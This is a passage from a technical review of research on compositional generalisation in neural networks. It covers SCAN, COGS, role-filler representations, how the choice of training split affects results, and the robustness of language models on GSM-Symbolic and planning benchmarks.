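Collapse cannot explain why the early networks failed on "jump" in SCAN, because they had trained on the word many times, though only as a complete command. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that the training data fit the simple but wrong rule that a command of more than one word never involves jumping. A network that learns this rule makes no mistakes in training but fails the whole test.

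The pressure towards this rule is similar to the pressure on unseen tokens. JUMP is a wrong answer in every longer training command, so training lowers its score in those commands.

Li and colleagues prevented the network from learning the rule by giving each word two embeddings, one that determines the order of the actions and one that determines what each action is. For "jump twice after look", the network uses the first embeddings to attend to "look", then to "jump", then to "jump" again. At each step, it uses only the second embedding of the selected word to choose the action, which gives LOOK JUMP JUMP. The network can therefore learn the action for "jump" from the single-word command, and learn what "twice" and "after" do from commands with other verbs.

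Two embeddings would not help if the first one still marked "jump" as an exception. Li and colleagues therefore added random noise to both embeddings during training and penalised large values, which discourages the network from storing distinctions it doesn't need. They also did not feed the network's previous actions back into it, since these would reveal which verbs the command contained.

Accuracy on the "jump" test rose to 98.8 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier network in the comparison. On a version of the "daxy" translation test, the number of sentences counted as correct rose from one to five out of eight, and the other three were acceptable translations that differed from the reference. The method also worked when a single word carried both kinds of information. In a task that required putting adjectives into a fixed order, the network had to encode both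 that "rubber" was a material and which material it was. The network got every test example right, while a standard LSTM got 2.1 per cent right.

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) also separates two kinds of information to handle "jump". *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) similarly adds a separate lexicon that translates individual words into output symbols. With most lexicon setups, an LSTM reached 99 per cent on the "jump" test in at least one run. An alternative method, which adds artificial training examples, succeeded in every run.

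These remedies work partly because their designers knew that each verb in SCAN stands for one action, regardless of the words around it. Success on "jump" is also weak evidence of other kinds of generalisation. According to *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021), the test mainly requires a network to recognise that "jump" belongs to the same class as the other verbs. Most models with nearly perfect scores on this test get less than 10 per cent right on SCAN splits with maximum compound divergence, where they may have to apply "twice" to a whole phrase such as "jump around left" for the first time.

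Training on more verbs should also make the class easier to learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes SCAN commands as templates with slots for four action words and two directions. Without "jump", only three action words remain, so a network can learn each one's uses separately. With hundreds of verbs, a shared rule would be much more compact than separate ones, and one more verb would be less of an exception.

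The template theories and the logic experiments support this idea, though neither involved SCAN. In the logic experiments, however, training on more symbols did not enable the standard transformer to write a symbol it had not seen, which suggests a limit. Variety can help a network learn that "jump" is an ordinary verb, but the network must still overcome what it has learned about when to write JUMP. It may also need an architecture that can reuse what it has learned, as the looped transformers did with facts they had seen only in isolation.

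### Objects linked only by a label

"Jump" at least stands for a single action, as other verbs do, but in ConceptWorld only a shared label links the f-pentomino to the red square. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) offers a theory that helps explain why such a link may not be enough for a network to generalise.

Their theory concerns kernel models, which make predictions by comparing a new input x with each training example xᵢ:

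f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ).

K measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights aᵢ but cannot change K. Some very wide neural networks behave approximately this way. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

They prove that such a model can only add up values for components and combinations of components that it saw in training. For an input with two components, its output on a training example is

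f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂),

where the last term belongs to that particular pair. This term lets the model memorise any training set. For a new pair the term is missing, and the model has only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) to go on.

This makes it impossible to extend equivalences transitively. Suppose that A, B and C are equivalent, and so are D, E and F, but the two groups differ. After learning some of the pairs, a model should infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. Let a positive output mean "equivalent" and a negative one "not equivalent". For four new pairs, the model then needs

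f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0, but
f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0.

The two sums in the first line contain the same four values as the two in the second, so the two lines must have the same total, and one total cannot be positive while the other is negative. More training on other pairs does not remove this contradiction. A model can still infer orderings, because subtracting ranks is a form of addition. Given A > B and B > C, it can give each item a rank and infer A > C by subtracting C's rank from A's.

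A model may fail even on tasks that addition can solve. If it has to add the hidden values of two symbols, it may partly memorise the training pairs instead of learning each symbol's full value. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one of their examples, the model gets every training sum right, but its answers for new pairs are two-thirds as large as they should be.

Models can also fail by learning a shortcut. In one task, a context signal indicates which of two features to use. In the hardest version, the context alone predicts the answer for two-thirds of the training examples, and some models rely on it and get every test example wrong.

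Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers showed both problems when each input combined two images for the addition task or three for the context task. Their answers to new sums were too small, and they did worse than chance on the hardest context task. A model that only added up values predicted their responses well. However, addition can solve all the tasks in these tests, so the results don't show that deep networks can't extend equivalences. Unlike a kernel model, a deep network can change its internal representations during training, which might make its representations of two objects with the same label more similar.

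The theory may explain the failure in ConceptWorld, though neither Lippl and Stachenfeld nor Klinger and colleagues tested this. The network had to classify two f-pentominoes as a pair of type 1, because an f-pentomino is the same type as a red square and two red squares make a pair of type 1. In a kernel model, a shared label doesn't make the f-pentomino any more similar to the red square, and what the model learned about the combination of two squares applies only to squares. For a pair of f-pentominoes, it can use only what it learned about each one separately, so it wrongly classifies the picture as a single object of type 1, as ResNet did.

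This can be only part of the explanation, because a model could in principle solve the ConceptWorld task by addition. Counting the objects and adding up their types would give the right label for every pair, so the proof about equivalences does not apply directly. At most, the theory explains why training would not particularly favour this solution when the training pictures never showed a pentomino next to anything else.

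### Whether networks bind fillers to roles

Test scores alone, including these low ones, cannot show whether networks represent roles and fillers separately, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A network may pass a test by a shortcut that does not need this structure. If it fails, it may lack the structure, or have it but be unable to use it. Vegner and colleagues give ReCOGS as an example, since reformatting the formulas was enough to raise scores.

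Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer on problems built from new combinations of hidden factors. They could read the correct factors from its internal vectors, yet the transformer still got the new combinations wrong. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received those factors explicitly. Finding the right information inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses it. A better test is to change the information and see whether the output changes accordingly.

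McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with a method called DISCOVER. They start from a precise proposal about how a vector could store fillers in roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers "cats" and "dogs" occupy the roles of subject and object. Simply adding the word vectors would give the same result for "dogs chase cats". Their proposal therefore combines each filler vector fᵢ with a role vector rᵢ before adding:

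E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other. W and b then reshape the total into an ordinary vector E. DISCOVER adjusts the parts of this equation until E is as close as possible to the network's vectors, then replaces them with E. If the network still gives the right output, the equation has captured the information the network needs.

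The method worked well on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. McCoy and colleagues then applied it to GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. They replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer, and the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

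They could also edit single fillers and roles. They took the model's vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and moved "polite" from the object's role to the subject's. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average. To change a filler, they usually had to edit only that word's vectors, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other words.

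This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses something like roles and fillers on these tasks. It doesn't show that the model uses nothing else, and McCoy and colleagues had to choose the roles before fitting the equation.

They also checked whether the network stores each pairing separately, with unrelated vectors for "C in third place" and "D in third place". They withheld some pairings while fitting the equation and tested whether it could predict them, which would be impossible if the pairings had nothing in common. It could for all the networks except the transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

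Those pairings were missing only from the equation, and the networks had trained without any such restriction, so this does not test the networks' substitutivity. The result shows that networks represent pairings systematically once they have learned them, but it does not show what happens when a filler has never appeared in a role.

Networks with such orderly representations still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks develop the order only for combinations that appear in training. They give the example of word2vec, an early system that assigns a vector to each word. Its vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector there.

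## How the choice of training examples changes both results

If networks develop orderly representations only for combinations they train on, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, then a test score depends heavily on which combinations the experimenter leaves out. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, 2026) trained the same small transformers on many different splits of similar tasks, and the models' scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect.

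### Different instructions that do the same thing

Each task applies a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. Pruthi and colleagues made two sets of six functions. In one set, every function is a random code that replaces each letter with a different one. In the other, the functions edit strings. For example, `sort` puts the letters in alphabetical order, `filter` keeps only the vowels, and `mode` returns the most frequent letter. Direct models were trained on only the final output, while step-by-step models also learned to write out every intermediate result.

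In the first experiments, training and test sequences had the same number of steps, between two and six. A random 80 per cent of the sequences went into training. Direct models got every new sequence of codes wrong, even those with only two steps. They did much better with the string functions, especially on sequences of four to six steps. Transformers with 12 layers showed the same pattern as those with three, so a shortage of layers does not explain it.

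Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to composition equivalence, where two different sequences of operations compute the same overall function. For example, `repeat reverse` and `reverse repeat` give the same output for every string, and both turn `A B` into `B A B A`. If training includes `reverse repeat`, a network that ignores the order of the functions will get `repeat reverse` right without having learned to apply one function to the result of another. By contrast, `echo reverse` and `reverse echo` are not equivalent, because the first turns `A B` into `B A A` and the second turns it into `B B A`. Equivalent sequences are common with string functions but very rare with random codes. For instance, sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter, so applying `sort` before or after `mode` gives the same result.

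Adding the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged, was enough to raise the direct models' score on the codes from zero to nearly perfect. Six codes and one identity can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but the identity's position does not affect the result, so these orders compute only 720 functions, with seven orders for each. When a random 80 per cent of the orders are used for training, the chance that none of a test sequence's six equivalents is among them is about 0.2⁶, or 0.006 per cent.

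Pruthi and colleagues then sorted the six-step sequences of string functions into groups of equivalents and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6% | 10% | 22% | 45% | 78% |

Another version of this comparison gave 4 per cent at one end and 70 per cent at the other. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the smallest Gemma 3 model in the earlier comparison of unused tokens, showed the same trend after fine-tuning.

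These results depend on what counts as equivalent. For the table, two sequences went into the same group if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of 1,000 random inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required a 95 per cent match instead, direct models scored 84 per cent on a split that supposedly had no equivalents in training, because many near-equivalents remained in the training set. The looser definition has a drawback too. The two groups they show in detail differ mainly in their last functions, so withholding a whole group can also withhold the usual endings of its sequences. Some of the low scores in the table may come from those unfamiliar endings. This problem does not affect the zero on the codes, which came from an ordinary random split.

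### Programs with the same output

To see whether this matters for a larger model, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to predict the output of short programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and included four of the six in the training set for none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the total number of training examples the same.

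Accuracy rose substantially as the training set included more of the problems, but improved very little on problems left out of it. The same happened with random strings in place of the function names, so the model was not just matching names to answers. A model that has trained on four solutions to a problem can learn what any solution should return, and may then predict the output of a fifth without following its code.

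The case study is less conclusive than the controlled experiments. Solutions to the same problem may use different libraries and methods, so Pruthi and colleagues could not control the length of the programs or the order of their operations. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also assume that Llama had not been trained on this task, which they checked only by testing the model without fine-tuning. They leave open whether the results of their controlled experiments, which used simple sequences, extend to branching structures.

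### Where each function appears

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences with the trained number of steps, whether or not the training data contained equivalents. When the number of steps changed, they did well only if it stayed close to the trained number.

Every sequence in this experiment had seven slots, with the identity function filling any spare ones. Sequences with more steps were therefore no longer than the others, which removes one of the usual problems with tests of depth but creates another. A three-step sequence has the identity in four slots, while a six-step sequence has it in only one. Each of the other functions therefore appears in any given slot half as often when training on three-step sequences as when testing on six-step ones.

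Pruthi and colleagues call this aspect of a split module coverage: how evenly each function appears in each position, in training compared with the test. They measure the mismatch as

D = (1/L) Σ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where L is the number of positions, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and the sum runs over all positions. D is zero when every function is equally common in each position in both sets. It grows when the test relies on functions that training rarely put in those positions, and becomes infinite if training never put them there. Going from three steps to six in the experiment above gives a D of about 0.40. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring functions.

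The number of steps and the coverage changed together here, so this experiment alone cannot show which of them caused the failures. Pruthi and colleagues therefore skewed the functions' positions while keeping the number of steps constant. Accuracy fell steadily as D grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. The strongest skew also cut the number of different training sequences from 360 to 50, but coverage still had a clear effect when they controlled for this loss of variety. A model may therefore fail at a new number of steps because familiar functions appear in unfamiliar positions, which is closer to a failure of substitutivity.

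Equivalence can mislead even when a model writes out its steps. Step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after a wrong intermediate result on the string functions, though never on the codes. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore miss errors in the steps.

### Exchanging fragments that behave alike

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) describe precisely how far a learner can get by substitution alone. They first published this idea as the "coverage principle", which differs from module coverage.

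Suppose training includes `echo reverse A B` and `echo swap A B`, which have the same output, `B A A`. This is evidence that `reverse A B` and `swap A B` are interchangeable. If training also includes `repeat reverse A B`, a learner can work out the output of `repeat swap A B` by exchanging one fragment for the other. The coverage of a training set is every input that the learner can reach from a training example through a chain of such exchanges. A learner that relies only on exchanges has no basis for predicting the output of any other input.

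Chang and colleagues tested this with transformers that had to compute f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where both functions were random tables over 50 tokens. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance (2 per cent). Inside it, accuracy depended on how many shared contexts showed that two fragments were interchangeable. One shared context was enough in principle, but networks learned much faster and more reliably with several.

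They also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n tokens, and k shared contexts required for each exchange, the number of training examples must grow roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The number of examples needed therefore grows as the number of tokens raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In experiments, this exponent was between 2.13 and 2.28 for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with no clear benefit from size. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires nearly five times as many examples. Writing out the intermediate result reduced the amount of data needed.

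Exchanges are much less useful when both steps of a task use the same part of the input. In the task f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂), two fragments with the same intermediate result can still lead to different answers, because x₂ also affects the second step directly. Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on most of the possible combinations in such a task, but it did not generalise fully within the normal training time.

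Their theory covers only inputs of a fixed length, so it does not explain how a network could handle a longer instruction. They attribute that ability to a separate mechanism, reusing one operation in several places, which looped transformers are designed to do.

But exchanges can make a network look productive when it is not. On the string functions, the direct models of Pruthi and colleagues seemed to handle new numbers of steps if these were close to the number in training. An additional step often leaves the result unchanged, so a sequence with a new number of steps may compute a function the network has already learned. Similarly, `reverse reverse reverse A B` has a depth of three but always gives the same result as `reverse A B`, so a network that gets it right may simply be treating the long instruction as a synonym for the short one. On the codes, where changing the number of steps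 changes the function, direct models failed at every new number.

### Variety in the training examples

A training set can also contain many examples but too little variety. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* tests this with pairs of SCAN commands. In training, one verb never appears in the first command of a pair, while in the test it always does. The researchers varied how evenly the training set spread eight verbs over the second command, and measured this by entropy,

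H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of examples with a given verb. H is 0 if the second command always has the same verb and 3 if all eight are equally common.

Transformers did poorly at low entropy and almost perfectly at high entropy. Varying the number of different examples between 3,000 and 6,000 made little difference, and larger models did no better. At an entropy of 2, a transformer got nearly everything right when all eight verbs appeared in the second command, some only rarely, but about 80 per cent right when only four appeared, all equally often. So a network can pass or fail the same substitution test depending on the other verbs in its training examples.

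In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) make a similar argument about new structures. They suggest that lexical cases in COGS are easier than structural ones because the training set has many different nouns and verbs but few ways of building a phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built in the same way, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set improved results on moved modifiers. In more than a hundred variants of SCAN, this kind of variety helped lexical and structural generalisation equally. If a network sees noun phrases in many forms, it may be less likely to treat one of those forms as limited to objects.

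Some researchers think the moved-modifier test is unfair. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the differences between scores on COGS reflect deep properties of the tasks. According to Moisio and colleagues, this argument relies on a definition by Geiger and colleagues (2019), under which a task is fair if the training examples include each function with every kind of argument it takes in the test. Moisio and colleagues consider this too strict, and point out that all three structural cases in COGS fail it. Two of those are the depth cases, so anyone who requires tasks to meet this definition must also reject the usual tests of productivity.

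The range of depths in the training examples also matters. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), training on problems of depth two and four improved results by 20 percentage points at depth six but only 7 at depth eight. Adding problems of depth eight to the training set removed much of the remaining failure at that depth. A model's apparent maximum depth can thus depend on the greatest depth in its training examples, although learning one more depth did little to improve results at the next.

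### Words met in pre-training

Pre-trained models add the problem of uncontrolled lexical exposure, because the experimenter controls only the last part of their training. The "hedgehog" test in COGS, for example, works only if the word has never appeared as an object in a network's training data, but the web text in T5's pre-training almost certainly used it that way.

Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced such words with invented ones like "bahufowu". T5's accuracy on the lexical cases fell from 96 per cent to between 74 and 80 per cent. When they used entirely new tokens instead, it fell to between 7 and 37 per cent. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms the main finding, as replacing words drastically lowered the scores of pre-trained models but not those of models without pre-training.

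The original scores therefore overstate T5's substitutivity, but the size of the drop doesn't directly measure by how much. Kim and colleagues also tested the replacements in the same roles as in training. With invented words, T5 got 70 to 78 per cent right in these familiar roles, about the same as in new ones, so its difficulty was with the words themselves. With new tokens, accuracy in the best case was 79 per cent in familiar roles but 37 per cent in new ones. New tokens may also put pre-trained models at a particular disadvantage, since a small T5 without pre-training did far better with them than the fully pre-trained version.

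The same problem affects models that work with pictures. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Its accuracy fell steadily as the test included fewer pairings from its training data.

### More data and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, provide strong evidence that networks can succeed even when a test does not repeat something from training, although these results might suggest otherwise. They trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no special mechanism for composition, on tasks that each combine a few modules from a larger set, such as three out of 16. Each module is a set of weights, and the sum of the chosen modules' weights defines the function that the network has to imitate.

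With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the perceptrons handled new combinations almost perfectly. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a perceptron can approximate every combination with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially more neurons. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

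Success depended on which combinations the training set contained. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. If modules 1 to 3 never occur with modules 4 to 6, the data do not determine how the two groups combine. Van der Velde and colleagues created this situation by training networks on sentences that never mixed their four groups of words. Scores fell when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) likewise found in experiments on vision models that the diversity of the data mattered, not just the amount.

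A difference in the number of combinations could plausibly reconcile this with the zeros for direct models on the codes. With two steps, those models trained on only 24 sequences. Each sequence replaces 26 letters, so a network can fit them all by memorising 624 replacements and has little to gain from a general method. The tasks of Redhardt and colleagues have far more combinations, which makes memorising harder. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. Adding modules together does not require a network to use one result as the input to the next step, and Redhardt and colleagues used a score that gives credit for nearly correct answers.

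Their networks also never had to combine more modules than they had combined in training. The result is therefore good evidence that scale can produce substitutivity when the training set covers the modules well, but it does not test productivity.

### How to test one sense at a time

Some existing tests already separate the two senses fairly well. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses one split with training programs of up to four lines and test programs of five, and another in which one operation appears in training only on its own and the test combines it with others. The results above suggest a stricter procedure:

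1. Choose one thing to withhold. For substitutivity, withhold a filler from one role, such as `echo` directly after `repeat`, and keep the depth the same in training and test. For productivity, withhold every instruction above a certain depth, but include every function and every neighbouring pair of functions from the test in training.
2. Match everything else as closely as possible, including the length of inputs and outputs, the number of functions, and how often each function appears in each position.
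3. Run the training and test instructions on many random strings, and remove any test instruction that computes the same function as a training instruction. Withholding `repeat reverse` is no use if `reverse repeat` remains in training. The strings must be long enough to tell functions like `reverse` and `swap` apart.
4. As a control for difficulty, train a second network on the same number of examples, including some of the withheld kind.
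5. For a pre-trained model, use invented words, and test them in familiar roles as well as new ones.

Functions that take two strings make it possible to change the depth and almost nothing else:

```
depth 2    append repeat A B , reverse C D     A B A B D C
depth 3    append A B , reverse repeat C D     A B D C D C
```

Both instructions have the same eight tokens and three functions, and both outputs have six letters. Training at depth two can include `reverse repeat C D` and `append A B , reverse C D`, so every neighbouring pair in the second instruction can already have appeared in training. If the strings vary in length, `reverse` and `repeat` can also appear in the same positions in training as in the test.

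## Both tests applied to pre-trained language models

This procedure works only if the experimenter controls the training set. Nobody outside the developer of a large language model knows what its training text contained, and even the developer could hardly list every problem depth in it or every role in which each word appears. A correct answer may show generalisation, or the training text may have contained nearly the same problem, as T5's almost certainly contained "hedgehog" as an object.

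One way round this is to invent the material. In *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about randomly generated universities, such as whether a given professor teaches a course that a given student takes. The models, which combined BERT with a network for processing graphs, could not have learned the answers in pre-training. They did poorly on chains of relations whose lengths were missing from training and on new combinations of relations. The substitutivity test, however, replaces a name like "Professor2" with a phrase like "the supervisor of GraduateStudent5", which adds a step, so it also tests depth.

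More often, researchers take a problem that models can already solve and change one thing about it. They test substitution by changing the names, numbers or symbols while keeping the reasoning the same, and depth by adding steps while keeping the vocabulary much the same. If accuracy falls, the model depended on something in the original version. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the model generalises, because the training text may have contained similar variants. The problems with added steps are also only known to be deeper than the original, not deeper than those in the training text, so these tests measure productivity less directly than a test with a known training set.

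### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. In one problem, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. With prices of $0.80 and $0.70 and a 40-minute call, the answer is $29, but the steps are the same.

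Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem and had 25 models solve them step by step. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) soon challenged this conclusion on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointing out that each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. For a model that gets 88 per cent right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 percentage points. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88 to 82.1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. When the models were tested separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new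 versions, and one did significantly better. An analysis of all the models together found weak evidence of a general decline.

The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template generates only totals of 100 or more. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the sums right from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent, even if it reasoned perfectly.

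Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for the dependence between versions of the same problem. Eight models showed a significant change, but controlling for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of them. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop disappeared whenever the researchers reworded the prompt, and the only explanation they could find was that these models had learned patterns from the original problems. Memorisation therefore seems to occur in a few small models, but the data don't support it as a general explanation.

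Mirzadeh and colleagues have conceded that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reply that a model that truly understood a question would answer every renamed version correctly, so a mixture of right and wrong answers is itself a failure. This is a fair point about substitutivity, since the equation f(s(x)) = s′(f(x)) applies to each pair of questions, whatever the average score. Most of the models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers must have varied because the words and numbers changed. But the variation shows only that the models were unreliable, since a model can use the right method every time and still make mistakes on some versions.

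This weakness has largely gone in newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems to varying degrees and found that changes in wording and format had little effect on the stronger models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of alteration to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent and some open-weight models lost about as much. All the models handled substitutions of meaning fairly well, and the large losses came mostly from changes to how the problem was presented.

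### More clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer by adding clauses. One added clause lowers the price of the phone call again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the 60-minute call costs $24. A second added clause gives a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

Because both tests used the same models, we can compare the two drops in score directly. In the table, the change from substitution is the difference in score between the original problems and the versions with new names and numbers. The change from added clauses is the difference in score between those versions and the ones with two more clauses.

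| Accuracy (%) | Original | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Change from substitution | Change from added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | −5.9 | −37.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | −7.9 | −37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | +0.6 | −46.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | −3.3 | −19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | −0.1 | −6.9 |
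| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | +1.5 | −5.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | −3.3 | +1.3 |

Adding clauses lowered performance more than the other change did for every model tested except o1-preview, and for the small models the difference is far too large to be noise. The two changes are not on a common scale, though, because a test designer can always add more clauses. An added clause may also introduce a new kind of step, such as the discount, so the test does not vary depth alone.

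Arithmetic mistakes explain only part of the drop. Ivanova and colleagues object that more clauses mean more sums, and so more chances of a mistake, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97.1 per cent of the sums Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions to the longest problems were correct. The longest version of the phone problem takes about eight sums. At that rate the model would get all eight right 79 per cent of the time, but it solved only 42 per cent of the longest problems.

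By late 2024, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did as well on the longest problems as on the shorter ones. The best models no longer showed the failure at this depth, and it takes much deeper problems to find it again.

### Irrelevant clauses

The most widely quoted result from GSM-Symbolic is a failure to ignore a distraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent. The added clause tests neither productivity nor substitutivity, because the necessary steps and the other objects in the problem stay the same.

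*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the new study used Claude to write 945 similar ones. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. However, many of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one about a review that changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two. On the 117 questions whose extra clause GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

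GPT-4o also recovered, so the choice of questions explains the difference better than progress in the models does. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect, and a language model may have kept the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore. The kiwi problem also isn't obviously ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

### Planning with meaningless names

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, if a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London, a correct plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A formal description specifies what each action requires and what it changes. To test substitution, researchers replace every name with a random string, so that `drive` might become `xqvut`. The rules stay the same,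 so a conventional planning program still works the same way.

Early language models did very badly at planning, and some could not solve a single renamed problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that newer models do much better. They generated 360 new problems in eight areas, based on an international competition for planning programs, and checked every plan with a separate program.

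| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner when the names were meaningful, and almost as many when they were random. The old failure has therefore disappeared from the best of these models, although all the models still did somewhat better with meaningful names.

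Recognising familiar puzzles cannot explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with the renamed problems. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight areas despite the random names, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in total in those four areas, and also seven fewer in the four it never identified.

The remaining drop is not proof of memorisation either. Names carry useful information, and a person would also find it harder to plan with `xqvut` than with `drive`. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it was cut off.

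### Longer plans

The problems have also become much longer. PlanBench, a common earlier test, has problems about stacking at most five blocks, all solvable in 16 steps or fewer. The new set has problems with up to 477 blocks, some requiring more than 1,000 steps. Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models wrote several correct plans of more than 200 steps. GPT-5 wrote a correct 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts.

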